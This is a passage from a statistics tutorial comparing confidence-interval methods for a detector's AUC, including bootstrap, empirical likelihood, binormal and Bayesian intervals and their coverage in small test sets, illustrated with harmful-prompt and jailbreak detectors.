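The table gives the limits of four common 95% intervals. Â is the AUC on the test set, SE is DeLong's standard error, and qₚ is the p-quantile of the resampled AUCs, so 2.5% of them lie below q₀.₀₂₅. The remaining symbols are explained below.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Nine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | q₀.₀₂₅ | q₀.₉₇₅ | 0.60 to 1 |
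| Basic | 2Â − q₀.₉₇₅ | 2Â − q₀.₀₂₅ | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) | q at level α₁ | q at level α₂ | 0.40 to 1 |
| Studentized | Â − t₀.₉₇₅ × SE | Â − t₀.₀₂₅ × SE | does not exist |

The percentile interval always lies between 0 and 1. Computing it on the logit scale and transforming back gives the same interval as using the AUC directly. It also partly adjusts for skewness. When the resampled AUCs have a long tail toward 0.5, the interval extends further below the estimate than above it. Hesterberg calculates that, for the mean of a large skewed sample, the percentile interval makes only about a third of the skewness adjustment needed.

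The basic interval assumes that Â differs from the true AUC in the same way that resampled AUCs differ from Â. If resamples tend to fall 0.01 below Â, the basic interval moves up by 0.01, while the percentile interval moves down by 0.01 and doubles the bias. But an ordinary AUC estimate has no such bias. Its main problem is skewness, and the basic interval mirrors the percentile interval around Â, which puts the long tail on the wrong side. For the nine prompts, the estimate is 0.90 and the basic interval runs from 0.80 to 1.20, although AUC cannot exceed 1. Hesterberg calls the basic interval "almost the worst of everything" and advises against using it in practice.

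The BCa interval also uses percentiles of the resampled AUCs, but chooses different ones. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the lower level is

α₁ = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

and α₂ is the same with +1.96 in place of −1.96. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled AUCs below Â, and equals zero if that share is one half. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true AUC changes. *Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Interval Methods for GSCA* gives the usual estimate, which comes from the jackknife. If dᵢ is the average of all the leave-one-out AUCs minus the AUC without item i, then

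a = Σdᵢ³ / (6(Σdᵢ²)^(3/2)).

When z₀ and a are both zero, the levels are again 2.5% and 97.5%. If the resampled AUCs are also normally distributed, the result is the standard interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC estimate, as Efron and Narasimhan (2021) note in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*.

An AUC from a small test set can take only a few distinct values, so many resamples tie with Â. MedCalc counts half of these ties as below the estimate. For the nine prompts, 32% of resamples fall below 0.90 and 20% equal it, so 42% count as below and z₀ is −0.20. With a = −0.065, the percentile levels become 0.3% and 91.6%, and the interval runs from 0.40 to 1. If we counted none of the ties as below, z₀ would be −0.47 and the lower limit would drop to 0.25.

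The studentized interval, or bootstrap-t, replaces the multiplier 1.96 with multipliers estimated from the data. For each resample we compute

t* = (Â* − Â) / SE*,

where Â* is the AUC of the resample and SE* its own standard error from its own placement values. The values t₀.₀₂₅ and t₀.₉₇₅ in the table are percentiles of t*. Test sets that happen to give a high AUC also tend to give a small standard error, so an interval that uses 1.96 is too short exactly when the estimate is too high. The studentized interval measures this effect directly. Its weakness is that a bounded quantity such as the AUC has a standard error that varies a great deal with its value. For the correlation coefficient, which has the same problem, Hesterberg reports that the usual remedy is to studentize on a transformed scale. The logit is a natural candidate for the AUC.

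*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) surveys the BCa and studentized methods as ways to improve on the standard interval. In large samples, the coverage error of each limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n for these two methods, and in proportion to 1/√n for the percentile and standard intervals. In simulations, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that BCa had significantly higher coverage than the percentile method for a micro-averaged AUC at all nine sample sizes tested.

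### Small test sets and near-perfect detectors

The percentile interval for the nine prompts has an upper limit of exactly 1 because 37% of resamples have an AUC of 1. The harmful prompt that scored 0.4 is missing from 32% of resamples, and in another 5% it is present but both benign prompts that outscore it are missing. The upper limit can fall below 1 only if fewer than 2.5% of resamples have an AUC of 1.

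A larger test set does not necessarily solve this. Suppose a detector misranks only one of 500 harmful prompts. A resample omits that prompt with probability (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, which is again 37%. If there were three such prompts, a resample would omit all of them about 5% of the time, and if there were four, about 2%. The percentile interval therefore reaches 1 whenever three or fewer harmful prompts account for all the errors, and the same holds for benign prompts. This could be true of many of the best jailbreak detectors.

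The lower limit is also fragile. For the nine prompts, the percentile limit of 0.60 wrongly excludes 0.5, as does the plain interval's limit. The BCa limit of 0.40 is close to the logit interval's 0.41, but it depends on rare resamples in which the harmful prompt that scored 0.4 is drawn at least three times out of four. The studentized interval fails completely because 37% of resamples have an AUC of 1, which makes their standard error zero and t* infinite.

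Small classes also make bootstrap intervals too narrow. Resampling treats the spread of the test set as the spread of the population, which amounts to dividing by the class size m instead of m − 1 in the variance. This reduces the harmful class's contribution to the variance by a quarter with four harmful prompts, and by about 5% with 19. Hesterberg stresses that the size of each group matters, not the total. The percentile interval also lacks the larger multiplier that the t distribution provides in small samples. His expanded percentile interval compensates by using percentiles further into the tails, such as the 1.6th and 98.4th for a single sample of 20.

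When every harmful prompt outscores every benign one, no adjustment of this kind works, because every resample also has an AUC of 1. The percentile and basic intervals run from 1 to 1, and the acceleration and t* become zero divided by zero. Tehabsim and colleagues, who used 2,000 resamples for their intervals, tested a simple detector that measures how unpredictable the text is. They report that its AUC against SAA, an attack that appends a string of characters to the request, was 1.000 on three language models and 0.726 on a fourth. If the AUCs of 1.000 are exactly 1 and not rounded, the bootstrap would show no uncertainty about them.

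### How many resamples

Two people who analyse the same scores with different random seeds get slightly different limits. Efron suggested in 1993 that 1,000 resamples were enough for a confidence interval. Hesterberg argues for more, since computing has become cheap and the answer should not depend on the seed. He asks that the share of the full bootstrap distribution below the lower limit be between 2.25% and 2.75%, with 95% probability. This requires

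1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) ≤ 0.0025,

or about 15,000 resamples. He recommends 10,000 for routine use. With 2,000, the share can easily be anywhere from 1.8% to 3.2%. Robin and colleagues, whose package defaults to 2,000, found that this number settles only the first significant digit of a limit, while 10,000 gives a fair estimate of the second.

The number of resamples often has little practical effect on the interval for a full AUC. With 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts and a standard error of 0.0072, the interval extends 0.014 either side of the estimate, while the random error in its limits is about 0.0004 with 2,000 resamples and 0.0002 with 10,000. BCa limits can need more resamples because they lie further into the tails of the bootstrap distribution. At the 0.3% level used for the nine prompts, only about seven of 2,000 resamples lie beyond the limit.

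More resamples reduce only this simulation error. They bring the result closer to the distribution over every possible resample of the same test set, which is centred on the observed AUC, not the true one. For the nine prompts we have that complete distribution, so a million random resamples would give the same percentile interval of 0.60 to 1. We would need new prompts to learn whether the harmful prompt that scored 0.4 was a rare exception or typical of a quarter of harmful traffic.

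### Comparing two detectors

To compare two detectors on the same test set, we resample prompts and keep both scores for each prompt together. We compute the difference between the two AUCs in each resample and use percentiles of these differences as the ends of the interval. Robin and colleagues instead divide the observed difference by the standard deviation of the resampled differences and compare the result with a normal distribution.

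The second classifier from the nine-prompt example has an AUC of 0.85, against 0.90 for the first. In paired resamples, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.073, close to the 0.071 from the placement-value formula. Resampling separately for each classifier would lose the benefit of pairing and give 0.187. The paired percentile interval runs from 0 to 0.30. It contains no negative values because the second classifier never correctly orders a pair that the first gets wrong, so its AUC can't be higher than the first's in any resample. The formula's interval, −0.09 to 0.19, includes negative values, which would mean that the second classifier is better.

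Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, used the paired bootstrap to compare SEAV with StrongREJECT. SEAV scores whether a jailbroken model's answer would work by splitting the answer into steps, checking each against web sources and checking their order. StrongREJECT scores an answer against a rubric in a single model call. The researchers drew rows of the evaluation set with replacement 2,000 times, keeping the two scores for each response together, and calculated the difference in AUC each time. Their p-value is twice the share of resampled differences on the less common side of zero.

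Wu and colleagues compared SEAV with StrongREJECT on two datasets. The first contains 262 responses that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks or not. SEAV's AUC was 1.2 percentage points below StrongREJECT's 96.9%, with a 95% interval for the difference from −3.4 to +0.8 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two are statistically comparable. But the interval is also consistent with SEAV being as much as 3.4 points worse, even though SEAV uses about eight model calls and five searches per response.

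The second dataset, OrdSense, tests whether an evaluator notices steps in the wrong order. It presents 137 how-to procedures, each in its original order, in another valid order and in an order that breaks a dependency between steps. SEAV had an AUC of 91.6% and StrongREJECT 56.8%, a difference of 34.8 points with an interval from 29.5 to 40.0. The reported p-value is below 0.001, meaning none of the 2,000 resampled differences fell below zero. Drawing rows one at a time treats the three versions of a procedure as independent, but a gap this large probably doesn't depend on that assumption. The assumption can matter a great deal in other data. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, found that the ordinary bootstrap covered the true AUC far too rarely when several measurements came from the same animal, and that resampling whole animals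 largely fixed the problem.

AUC is undefined on a third dataset because all 154 of its responses are deliberately wrong answers and so belong to one class. Wu and colleagues applied the same resampling to the false-positive rate instead. SEAV labelled 42.2% of these responses as successful jailbreaks, which is 14.9 percentage points lower than the best competing evaluator (interval 7.1 to 22.7 points).

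### Prompts of a kind the test set lacks

A bootstrap resample can change how often each prompt appears, but it contains only prompts from the original test set. Tehabsim and colleagues tested the detector MTK on 850 harmful requests, with and without the strings that SAA appends. On the language model Llama-3, the AUC was 0.986 without the strings and 0.851 with them. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, a 95% interval around 0.986 would extend only about 0.006 either side, and a bootstrap interval should be similarly narrow. The bootstrap interval would not reflect the drop to 0.851, because every resample would consist of requests without the strings.

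## Likelihood and Bayesian intervals

A likelihood interval contains every AUC value under which the observed scores would not be too improbable. To find it, we take one trial AUC at a time and calculate how probable the scores would be if it were the true value. The earlier intervals instead start from the estimated AUC and measure how far it might vary.

For each trial AUC, we find the best-fitting explanation of the data with that AUC and divide its likelihood by that of the best-fitting explanation overall. The result is the likelihood ratio R, a number between 0 and 1. If the trial AUC is the true one, Wilks' theorem says that −2 ln R approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. The 95% point of that distribution is 3.84, the square of 1.96, so the 95% interval keeps every trial AUC with R above about 0.15.

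A likelihood interval need not be symmetric, and it normally stays between 0 and 1 because an AUC cannot fall outside that range. In *Confidence Intervals for AUC and pAUC by Empirical Likelihood*, Zhao, Ding and Zhou analysed a blood marker in 113 patients with brain haemorrhage. The estimated AUC was 0.731, and their interval ran from 0.623 to 0.821, extending further below the estimate than above it. DeLong's method gave an interval from 0.630 to 0.833.

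### Empirical likelihood from placement values

A likelihood usually requires a formula for the score distributions. Empirical likelihood, which the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988, replaces the formula with weights on the observed items. Qin and Zhou (2005), in *Empirical Likelihood Inference for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, adapted it to the AUC by weighting the placement values of the positive class, which here means the harmful prompts:

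1. Compute the placement values vᵢ of the m harmful prompts. In the nine-prompt test set they are 1, 1, 1 and 0.6.
2. Choose a trial AUC, A₀, and consider all sets of weights pᵢ that are positive, sum to 1 and satisfy Σpᵢvᵢ = A₀.
3. Among these, find the weights with the largest product. They have the form pᵢ = 1 / (m(1 + λ(vᵢ − A₀))), so the computer only has to search for the one number λ that makes the weighted mean come out right.
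4. Divide this product by the product of equal weights, (1/m)ᵐ, to get R.
5. Multiply −2 ln R by a scale factor r, and keep A₀ if the result is at most 3.84.

For the nine prompts, a lower trial AUC requires more weight on the harmful prompt that scored 0.4, and the likelihood ratio falls as the weights become more unequal.

| Trial AUC | Weight on the prompt at 0.4 | Weight on each other harmful prompt | R | Scaled −2 ln R |
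|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.22 | 1.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.11 | 2.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 4.50 |

The interval runs from 0.66 to 0.999.

The scale factor is necessary because Wilks' theorem assumes independent observations, and placement values are not independent. All four depend on the same five benign prompts, so an unusual benign sample would shift them together. The weights account only for the luck of the draw among harmful prompts. Qin and Zhou's factor is the share of the AUC's variance that this part represents,

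r = [Σ(vᵢ − Â)² / m²] / V,

where V is DeLong's variance. Here it is 0.0075 / 0.01375 = 0.545. Without it, the interval would be too short, from 0.71 to 0.994. The factor approaches 1 when benign prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones, since the benign sample then adds almost no uncertainty.

Qin and Zhou applied the method to data from a skin microscope used on 21 patients with melanoma and 51 with benign lesions. The AUC was 0.900, with an interval from 0.812 to 0.955. Their estimator counts a tie as a correctly ordered pair, which is harmless for continuous scores but would inflate the AUC of a classifier that grades prompts from 1 to 5.

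With few harmful prompts, the method can miss low AUC values. A weighted mean cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so the lower limit for the nine prompts could not fall below 0.6 at any confidence level. The logit interval for the same prompts extends down to 0.41.

Qin and Zhou also extend their method to combine data from several hospitals, which must all have the same AUC even if their score distributions differ. They add up the hospitals' log-likelihood ratios and find the cut-off by simulation. This extension would be poorly suited to combining attack families, because a detector's AUC can differ widely between them, as MTK's did.

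### Avoiding the scale factor

Zhao and colleagues put weights on both classes. The trial AUC must then equal the weighted share of correctly ordered pairs, where each pair's weight is the product of its two prompts' weights. Both sources of chance now enter the likelihood, and −2 ln R follows the ordinary chi-squared distribution without scaling. The calculation is harder, and Zhao and colleagues solve it by updating λ and the two sets of weights in turn until λ stops changing. *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Test/Confidence Interval for AUC or pAUC* (Zhou, Ding and Zhao, 2025) documents an R package for the method. For the nine prompts, this approach gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.995. The lower limit can fall below 0.6 because the weights can also shift toward the two benign prompts that caused the errors.

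Jackknife empirical likelihood keeps the simpler one-sample calculation and changes the values that receive the weights. Jing, Yuan and Zhou (2009), in *Jackknife empirical likelihood*, developed it for a broad class of statistics that includes the AUC. Adimari (2006), in *Nonparametric confidence intervals for the area under the ROC curve*, had already applied the idea to the AUC, following a 2005 version of their work. Each of the N items, harmful or benign, gets a pseudo-value

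Vᵢ = NÂ − (N − 1)Â₍₋ᵢ₎,

where Â₍₋ᵢ₎ is the AUC without item i. Removing the harmful prompt at 0.4 raises the AUC to 1, so its pseudo-value is 9 × 0.9 − 8 × 1 = 0.1. The other harmful prompts have pseudo-values of 1.17. The benign prompts at 0.6 and 0.5 have 0.6, and the remaining benign prompts have 1.1. The nine pseudo-values average 0.90, and we treat them as nine independent observations whose mean is the AUC.

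This works without a scale factor because the pseudo-values already have the right spread. Their variance divided by nine is 0.014, close to DeLong's 0.01375, since both classes contribute to it. *Smoothed jackknife empirical likelihood method for ROC curve* (Gong, Peng and Qi, 2010) proves the corresponding result for single points on the curve. That proof also requires the variance of the pseudo-values to estimate the variance of the statistic correctly. The method therefore still estimates a variance, though implicitly.

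*Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Method for U Statistics Based on Multivariate Samples* (Garg, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to three or more classes and defines the pseudo-values differently. Its definition does not fully correct for the smaller class size after removing an item, so the expected pseudo-value differs between classes of unequal size. With four harmful and five benign prompts, it would be 1.29 times the AUC for harmful prompts and 0.77 times the AUC for benign ones. The constraint must therefore subtract each item's own expected value instead of the trial AUC.

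Pseudo-values can exceed 1, and so can the interval. The interval for the nine prompts runs from 0.62 to 1.07, so it loses one of the main attractions of likelihood, which is staying within the possible range. Larger test sets mostly avoid the problem. Chen and Ning (2016), in *Adjusted Jackknife Empirical Likelihood*, used an enzyme level to distinguish 75 carriers of a muscle disease from 134 non-carriers. The AUC was 0.864, with a jackknife interval from 0.799 to 0.914. They also applied the method to the difference in AUC between two markers measured on the same people, which was 0.194 with an interval from 0.090 to 0.297.

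A trial AUC outside the range of the pseudo-values has no likelihood, because no weighted average of them can equal it. Chen and Ning fix this by adding an artificial pseudo-value on the far side of the trial AUC, so that suitable weights always exist. In the muscle disease example, the adjustment barely changed the interval, which became 0.798 to 0.915.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint*, instead weight every harmful-benign pair. They still need a scale factor, because pairs that share a prompt are dependent. But their approach leads to a useful shortcut. Without ties, each pair is simply right or wrong, so the likelihood is the same as for coin tosses. If we fix the scale factor at its value for the estimated AUC, the interval contains every A₀ for which

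2K[Â ln(Â/A₀) + (1 − Â) ln((1 − Â)/(1 − A₀))] ≤ 3.84,

where K = Â(1 − Â)/SE² is the equivalent number of independent pairs. This needs only a published AUC and its standard error. For an AUC of 0.997 with a standard error of 0.0027, K is about 410 and the interval runs from 0.988 to 0.9997. The plain interval was 0.992 to 1.002 and the logit interval 0.982 to 0.9995. The shortcut is unreliable in tiny test sets. For the nine prompts it gives a lower limit of 0.55, but recalculating the scale factor at each trial AUC, as Yu and colleagues do, raises that limit to 0.65.

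### The binormal model

A formula for the score distributions gives more precise answers when it is right. The binormal model assumes that harmful scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and benign scores one with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign score is then also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₁² + σ₀². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

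AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model also gives a smooth ROC curve, TPR = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(FPR)), with a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁.

Kottas and colleagues note that a plain interval around the binormal AUC can also extend beyond 1. The profile likelihood avoids this. For each trial AUC, we find the means and standard deviations that give that AUC and best fit the scores, then use their likelihood to calculate R. If we assume equal spread in the two classes, the nine prompts have an estimated AUC of 0.914 and a profile interval from 0.60 to 0.994.

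In small samples the chi-squared approximation is itself inaccurate. Cortese and Ventura (2009), in *Accurate likelihood inference on the area under the ROC curve*, apply a correction to the signed root of the likelihood ratio, which is

ρ = ±√(−2 ln R),

positive for trial values below the estimate and negative above it. The uncorrected interval keeps every trial AUC for which ρ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The corrected one uses

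ρ* = ρ + (1/ρ) ln(q/ρ)

in its place, where q is a second measure of the distance between the trial AUC and the estimate, computed from derivatives of the likelihood. The correction accounts for having to estimate the means and standard deviations as well as for the small sample. The error of the normal approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for ρ and to 1/n^(3/2) for ρ*.

Cortese and Ventura estimated an AUC of 0.95 from ultrasound measurements of ten patients at low risk of a ruptured aorta and ten at high risk. The plain interval ran from 0.897 to 0.994, the profile interval from 0.794 to 0.992, and the corrected interval from 0.764 to 0.989. The lower limit matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a detector, and here the corrected interval's was 0.13 below the plain interval's. Simulations support the lower value. With five items per class and a true AUC of 0.95, the three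 95% intervals had coverage of 68.5%, 89.9% and 95.0%. However, the simulated scores were normal with equal spread, as the intervals assume.

### Scores piled up near 0 and 1

Safety classifiers often report probabilities, and a confident classifier scores most benign prompts near 0 and most harmful ones near 1. These scores are far from normally distributed, because they cluster near the ends of the scale and have long tails toward the middle.

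A binormal fit can be badly biased when the scores aren't normal. Colak, Mutlu and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, simulated skewed scores whose logarithms were normal, with a true AUC of 0.85. The binormal fit to the raw scores was biased at every sample size. For their distributions, the formula's estimate tends to 0.70 as the sample grows, so a larger test set would produce a narrower interval around the wrong value.

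Taking logarithms would have removed the bias completely. Since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, the binormal model requires only that some increasing transformation make the scores in both classes normal. The logit is a natural choice for probabilities. For a linear probe, it recovers the weighted sum from which the probability was computed, and that sum is more likely to be roughly normal.

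We can also fit the curve without choosing a transformation. Colak and colleagues tested a method that estimates a and b from which prompt scores higher in each harmful-benign pair and the FPR when the threshold is set at the benign prompt's score. The method depends only on the ranks of the scores, and its bias on the skewed scores became negligible as the sample grew.

No transformation works for every test set. If the software rounds scores to exactly 0 or 1, the tied prompts stay tied and their logits are infinite. A detector might also catch one attack family almost perfectly and score another like benign text. The harmful scores then have two peaks, and a transformation that merges them will generally distort the benign scores. In these cases the empirical methods are safer because they make no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

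### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what we believe before seeing the test set. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, which describes what we should believe afterwards. A 95% credible interval for the AUC contains 95% of the posterior probability, so, unlike with a confidence interval, we can say that the AUC has a 95% chance of lying in it, given the data, the model and the prior. A 95% credible interval doesn't necessarily contain the true AUC for 95% of repeated test sets, although the two kinds of interval usually agree closely when the test set is large and the model is right.

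Donald Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap requires almost no modelling. Where the ordinary bootstrap draws prompts with replacement, this version gives every prompt a random positive weight:

1. Draw a random number from an exponential distribution for each harmful prompt, and divide by their total so that the weights sum to 1.
2. Do the same for the benign prompts.
3. Compute the weighted share of correctly ordered pairs.
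4. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The interval for the nine prompts is 0.63 to 0.998. Unlike the ordinary percentile interval, it stays below 1, because every prompt keeps some weight.

We can also put priors on the binormal model's means and standard deviations. If both classes have the same standard deviation, and we use a standard prior that is flat on the means and on the logarithm of the standard deviation, we can sample from the posterior directly. To draw a variance, we divide the sum of the scores' squared deviations from their class means by a random draw from the chi-squared distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. We then draw each class mean from a normal distribution centered on its sample mean and calculate the AUC. For the nine prompts, repeated draws give a 95% credible interval of about 0.52 to 0.99.

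The prior matters most when every harmful prompt outscores every benign one. Suppose this happens with the 19 prompts of a small attack family. Matching each with a different benign prompt, as before, gives 19 independent pairs, all in the right order. If the true AUC is A, the probability of this is A¹⁹. With a flat prior on A between 0 and 1, there is a 95% posterior probability that the AUC exceeds 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861. A prior that favors high AUCs, proportional to A⁸ and with a mean of 0.9, raises this bound to 0.899. The 95% lower confidence bound needs no prior. It is 0.05^(1/19), or 0.854, the AUC at which we would see 19 correct pairs only 5% of the time.

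All three bounds are conservative because they leave out the pairs outside the matching. The gap of 0.038 between the two Bayesian bounds comes entirely from the prior, so anyone who reports a Bayesian bound should also state the prior. With 500 prompts in each class, the same two priors give bounds that differ by only about 0.0001.

### When the calculation fails

The last column of the table supposes that the harmful prompt at 0.4 had scored 0.65, just above the highest benign prompt.

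| Method | Nine prompts | With perfect separation |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood, harmful placement values | 0.66 to 0.999 | cannot be computed |
| Empirical likelihood, both classes | 0.58 to 0.995 | cannot be computed |
| Jackknife empirical likelihood | 0.62 to 1.07 | cannot be computed |
| Binormal profile likelihood, equal spread | 0.60 to 0.994 | 0.76 to 0.9995 |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 0.63 to 0.998 | 1 to 1 |
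| Binormal model with flat priors, equal spread | 0.52 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 0.999 |

When the sample AUC is 1, the empirical likelihood methods fail because all placement values and pseudo-values equal 1, so no weights can produce a lower average. Chen and Ning's artificial pseudo-value makes the calculation possible, but if we place it as in their proof, −2 ln R is 6.6 for every trial AUC below 1, and the interval contains only 1. The Bayesian bootstrap gives no probability to scores absent from the test set, so every draw has an AUC of 1.

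The binormal methods still work because they use the distances between scores as well as their order. The harmful prompt at 0.65 scores only slightly higher than the benign prompt at 0.6, and the fitted normal curves overlap there. The resulting interval depends on the assumed shape of the tails, and nine prompts are too few to test that assumption. A binormal fit based on ranks alone would fail like the others.

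Qin and Zhou's method can also fail when the AUC is below 1. If one of five benign prompts outscores every harmful prompt and the other four outscore none, every harmful prompt has a placement value of 0.8. The weighted mean is then 0.8 whatever the weights, so the method gives no interval. A single harmless question about explosives could cause this in a small test set. Weighting both classes avoids the problem because the weight on that benign prompt can also vary.

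## How often the intervals cover the truth in small test sets

The nine-prompt test set has so far produced more than a dozen 95% intervals, with lower limits from about 0.4 to 0.8. They cannot all have 95% coverage. Statisticians measure coverage by simulation. They choose a score distribution for each class, which determines the true AUC, then draw thousands of test sets, compute the intervals and count how many contain the true AUC. With 10,000 test sets, the measured coverage of a correct 95% interval is accurate to about 0.4 percentage points.

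### What the simulations found

Kottas and colleagues simulated test sets of 40, 100 and 200 items, with normally distributed scores, equal spread in the two classes, and true AUCs of about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With 20 items per class and an AUC of 0.9, the plain interval with DeLong's standard error covered the true AUC in 89% of runs. Coverage was 88% for an interval based on Bamber's variance and 90% for a plain binormal interval, even though the data followed the binormal model exactly. The logit interval covered the true AUC in 95% to 96% of runs at this size and in about 95% in the larger test sets. Kottas and colleagues report that Qin and Hotilovac, who compared nine nonparametric intervals in 2008, also favoured the logit interval, along with empirical likelihood.

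Kampf and colleagues used the same kind of scores but with 10 to 1,000 items per class. The table gives the coverage of three of their 95% intervals. The modified Wald interval is the one by Kottas and colleagues that needs only the AUC and the total number of items.

| Items per class | True AUC | DeLong | Kampf and colleagues | Modified Wald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 90.3% | 61.5% | 92.3% |
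| 10 | 0.92 | 79.1% | 0.4% | 85.8% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 94.5% | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 93.7% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 95.1% | 94.9% | 95.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.0% |

The new interval almost always misses the true AUC in the second row because it is far too short. Its average length was 0.013, while the estimated AUC had a standard deviation of 0.061. The logit transformation did not help, because the variance estimate itself is too small. In contrast, the modified Wald interval overestimates the variance when the test set is large and the AUC is high.

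Kottas and colleagues also tried the standard intervals for a single proportion, treating the AUC as a success rate over all N items. Coverage ranged from 92% to 98%, and was generally too low at an AUC of 0.7 and too high at 0.9. This happens because the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision as the test set changes with the AUC. For balanced classes with normal scores of equal spread, it is about 0.75N when the AUC is near 0.5 and exceeds N when the AUC is near 0.95. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees its coverage for a real proportion, but not for an AUC treated as one.

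Unequal class sizes hurt some methods much more than others. At a ratio of one to two, the logit interval had a median coverage of 95%. At one to nine, its median coverage was slightly below 95%, while the modified Wald interval's fell to 76%. With 40 items, that ratio leaves four in the smaller class, but the modified Wald interval is calculated as if that class had 20.

One result from the same study is doubtful. The modified Wald interval kept its coverage when the positive class had half the spread of the negative class, but coverage dropped sharply when the positive class had a larger spread. Swapping the two classes and reversing the order of the scores turns half the spread into double the spread and leaves the AUC unchanged, so with equal class sizes both cases should give the same coverage. The simulation may not have held the true AUC at its intended value. The logit interval also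 did badly in these runs, but DeLong's variance does not assume equal spread, so the interval's coverage should approach 95% as the test set grows.

Feng, Cortese and Baumgartner (2017), in *A comparison of confidence/credible interval methods*, ran a broader comparison of 29 methods on both normal and exponential scores. The methods differed more as the AUC rose and the sample shrank. Parametric methods tended to do better when their model of the scores was correct, and a method based on the Mann–Whitney statistic was generally the best nonparametric one.

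### A multiplier for very small classes

At five or ten items per class, even the logit interval has the wrong coverage, because it is too wide. Pauly, Asendorf and Konietschke (2014), in *Permutation Tests and Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC-Curve*, simulated four score distributions with AUCs from 0.5 to 0.8. With five items per class, the plain interval contained the true AUC too rarely, because the normal multiplier of 1.96 is too small on that scale. The same multiplier is too large on the logit scale, where coverage was close to 100%.

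They replace it with a multiplier computed from the data:

1. Pool all the scores and assign the harmful and benign labels at random, keeping the class sizes.
2. Compute the AUC of the relabelled scores, subtract 0.5 and divide by its standard error. For the logit interval, divide the logit of the AUC by the standard error of the logit.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results instead of −1.96 and 1.96.

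With random labels, the true AUC is 0.5, whatever the detector's AUC is. Pauly and colleagues prove that the procedure is still valid in large samples for any AUC, because dividing by the standard error makes the distribution approach the same normal curve.

For the nine prompts, we can list all 126 ways to assign the labels. If we count perfect separation as the most extreme result, the permutation multiplier is 3.41 on the plain scale and 1.69 on the logit scale. The plain interval widens to 0.50–1.30, and the logit interval narrows from 0.41–0.99 to 0.50–0.99. In the simulations, the logit interval with the permutation multiplier had coverage closest to 95% among the logit intervals, but it was still slightly too long. On the plain scale, every interval became too short at high AUCs, including the one with the permutation multiplier.

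### Why a high AUC is hard to cover

A good detector makes few ranking errors, and the standard error of its AUC depends almost entirely on those errors. The main risk is therefore a test set with no hard prompts, because the plain interval then lies above the true AUC.

An extreme case shows how this happens. Suppose a detector scores 10% of harmful prompts below every benign prompt, perhaps because they use a trick absent from its training data, and the other 90% above every benign prompt. Its AUC is 0.90. If we test it on 20 harmful prompts and at least as many benign ones, the estimated AUC and its confidence interval depend on how many of the 20 come from the low-scoring 10%.

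| Missed prompts among the 20 | Chance | Estimated AUC | Plain interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 1 | 1 to 1, misses | does not exist |
| 1 to 4 | 83.5% | 0.95 to 0.80 | covers 0.90 | covers 0.90 |
| 5 or 6 | 4.1% | 0.75 or 0.70 | covers 0.90 | misses |
| 7 or more | 0.2% | 0.65 or less | misses | misses |

The plain interval covers the true AUC in 87.6% of test sets, and almost all of the test sets where it fails to do so have no missed prompts. The logit interval covers the true AUC in 95.1% of the test sets for which it is defined. Adding benign prompts would not change these numbers, because every benign prompt has the same placement value.

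With more ordinary scores, the errors are spread over more prompts, but perfect separation still matters in tiny test sets. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, the AUC is 0.92 and there are 10 items per class, the scores separate the classes perfectly in about 9% of test sets. These test sets make up nearly half of the cases in which DeLong's interval missed the true AUC in the second row of the table from Kampf and colleagues.

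### A lower bound under perfect separation

*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood test for sepsis in which the model ranked all 28 patients above all 25 healthy people, so neither DeLong's method nor the bootstrap could give a usable interval. Treating the 28 × 25 = 700 pairs as independent would have given an interval from 0.995 to 1, but the pairs came from only 53 people.

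They reported a lower bound of 0.887 instead, from 25 pairs that share no person. The same formula, 0.05^(1/k), where k is the number of items in the smaller class, gave 0.854 for an attack family of 19 prompts. It works because perfectly separating the whole test set can be no more likely than ordering k disjoint pairs correctly.

This one-sided 95% bound holds at any sample size and for any score distribution, as long as the prompts are independent.

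| Items in the smaller class | Lower bound for the AUC |
|---|---|
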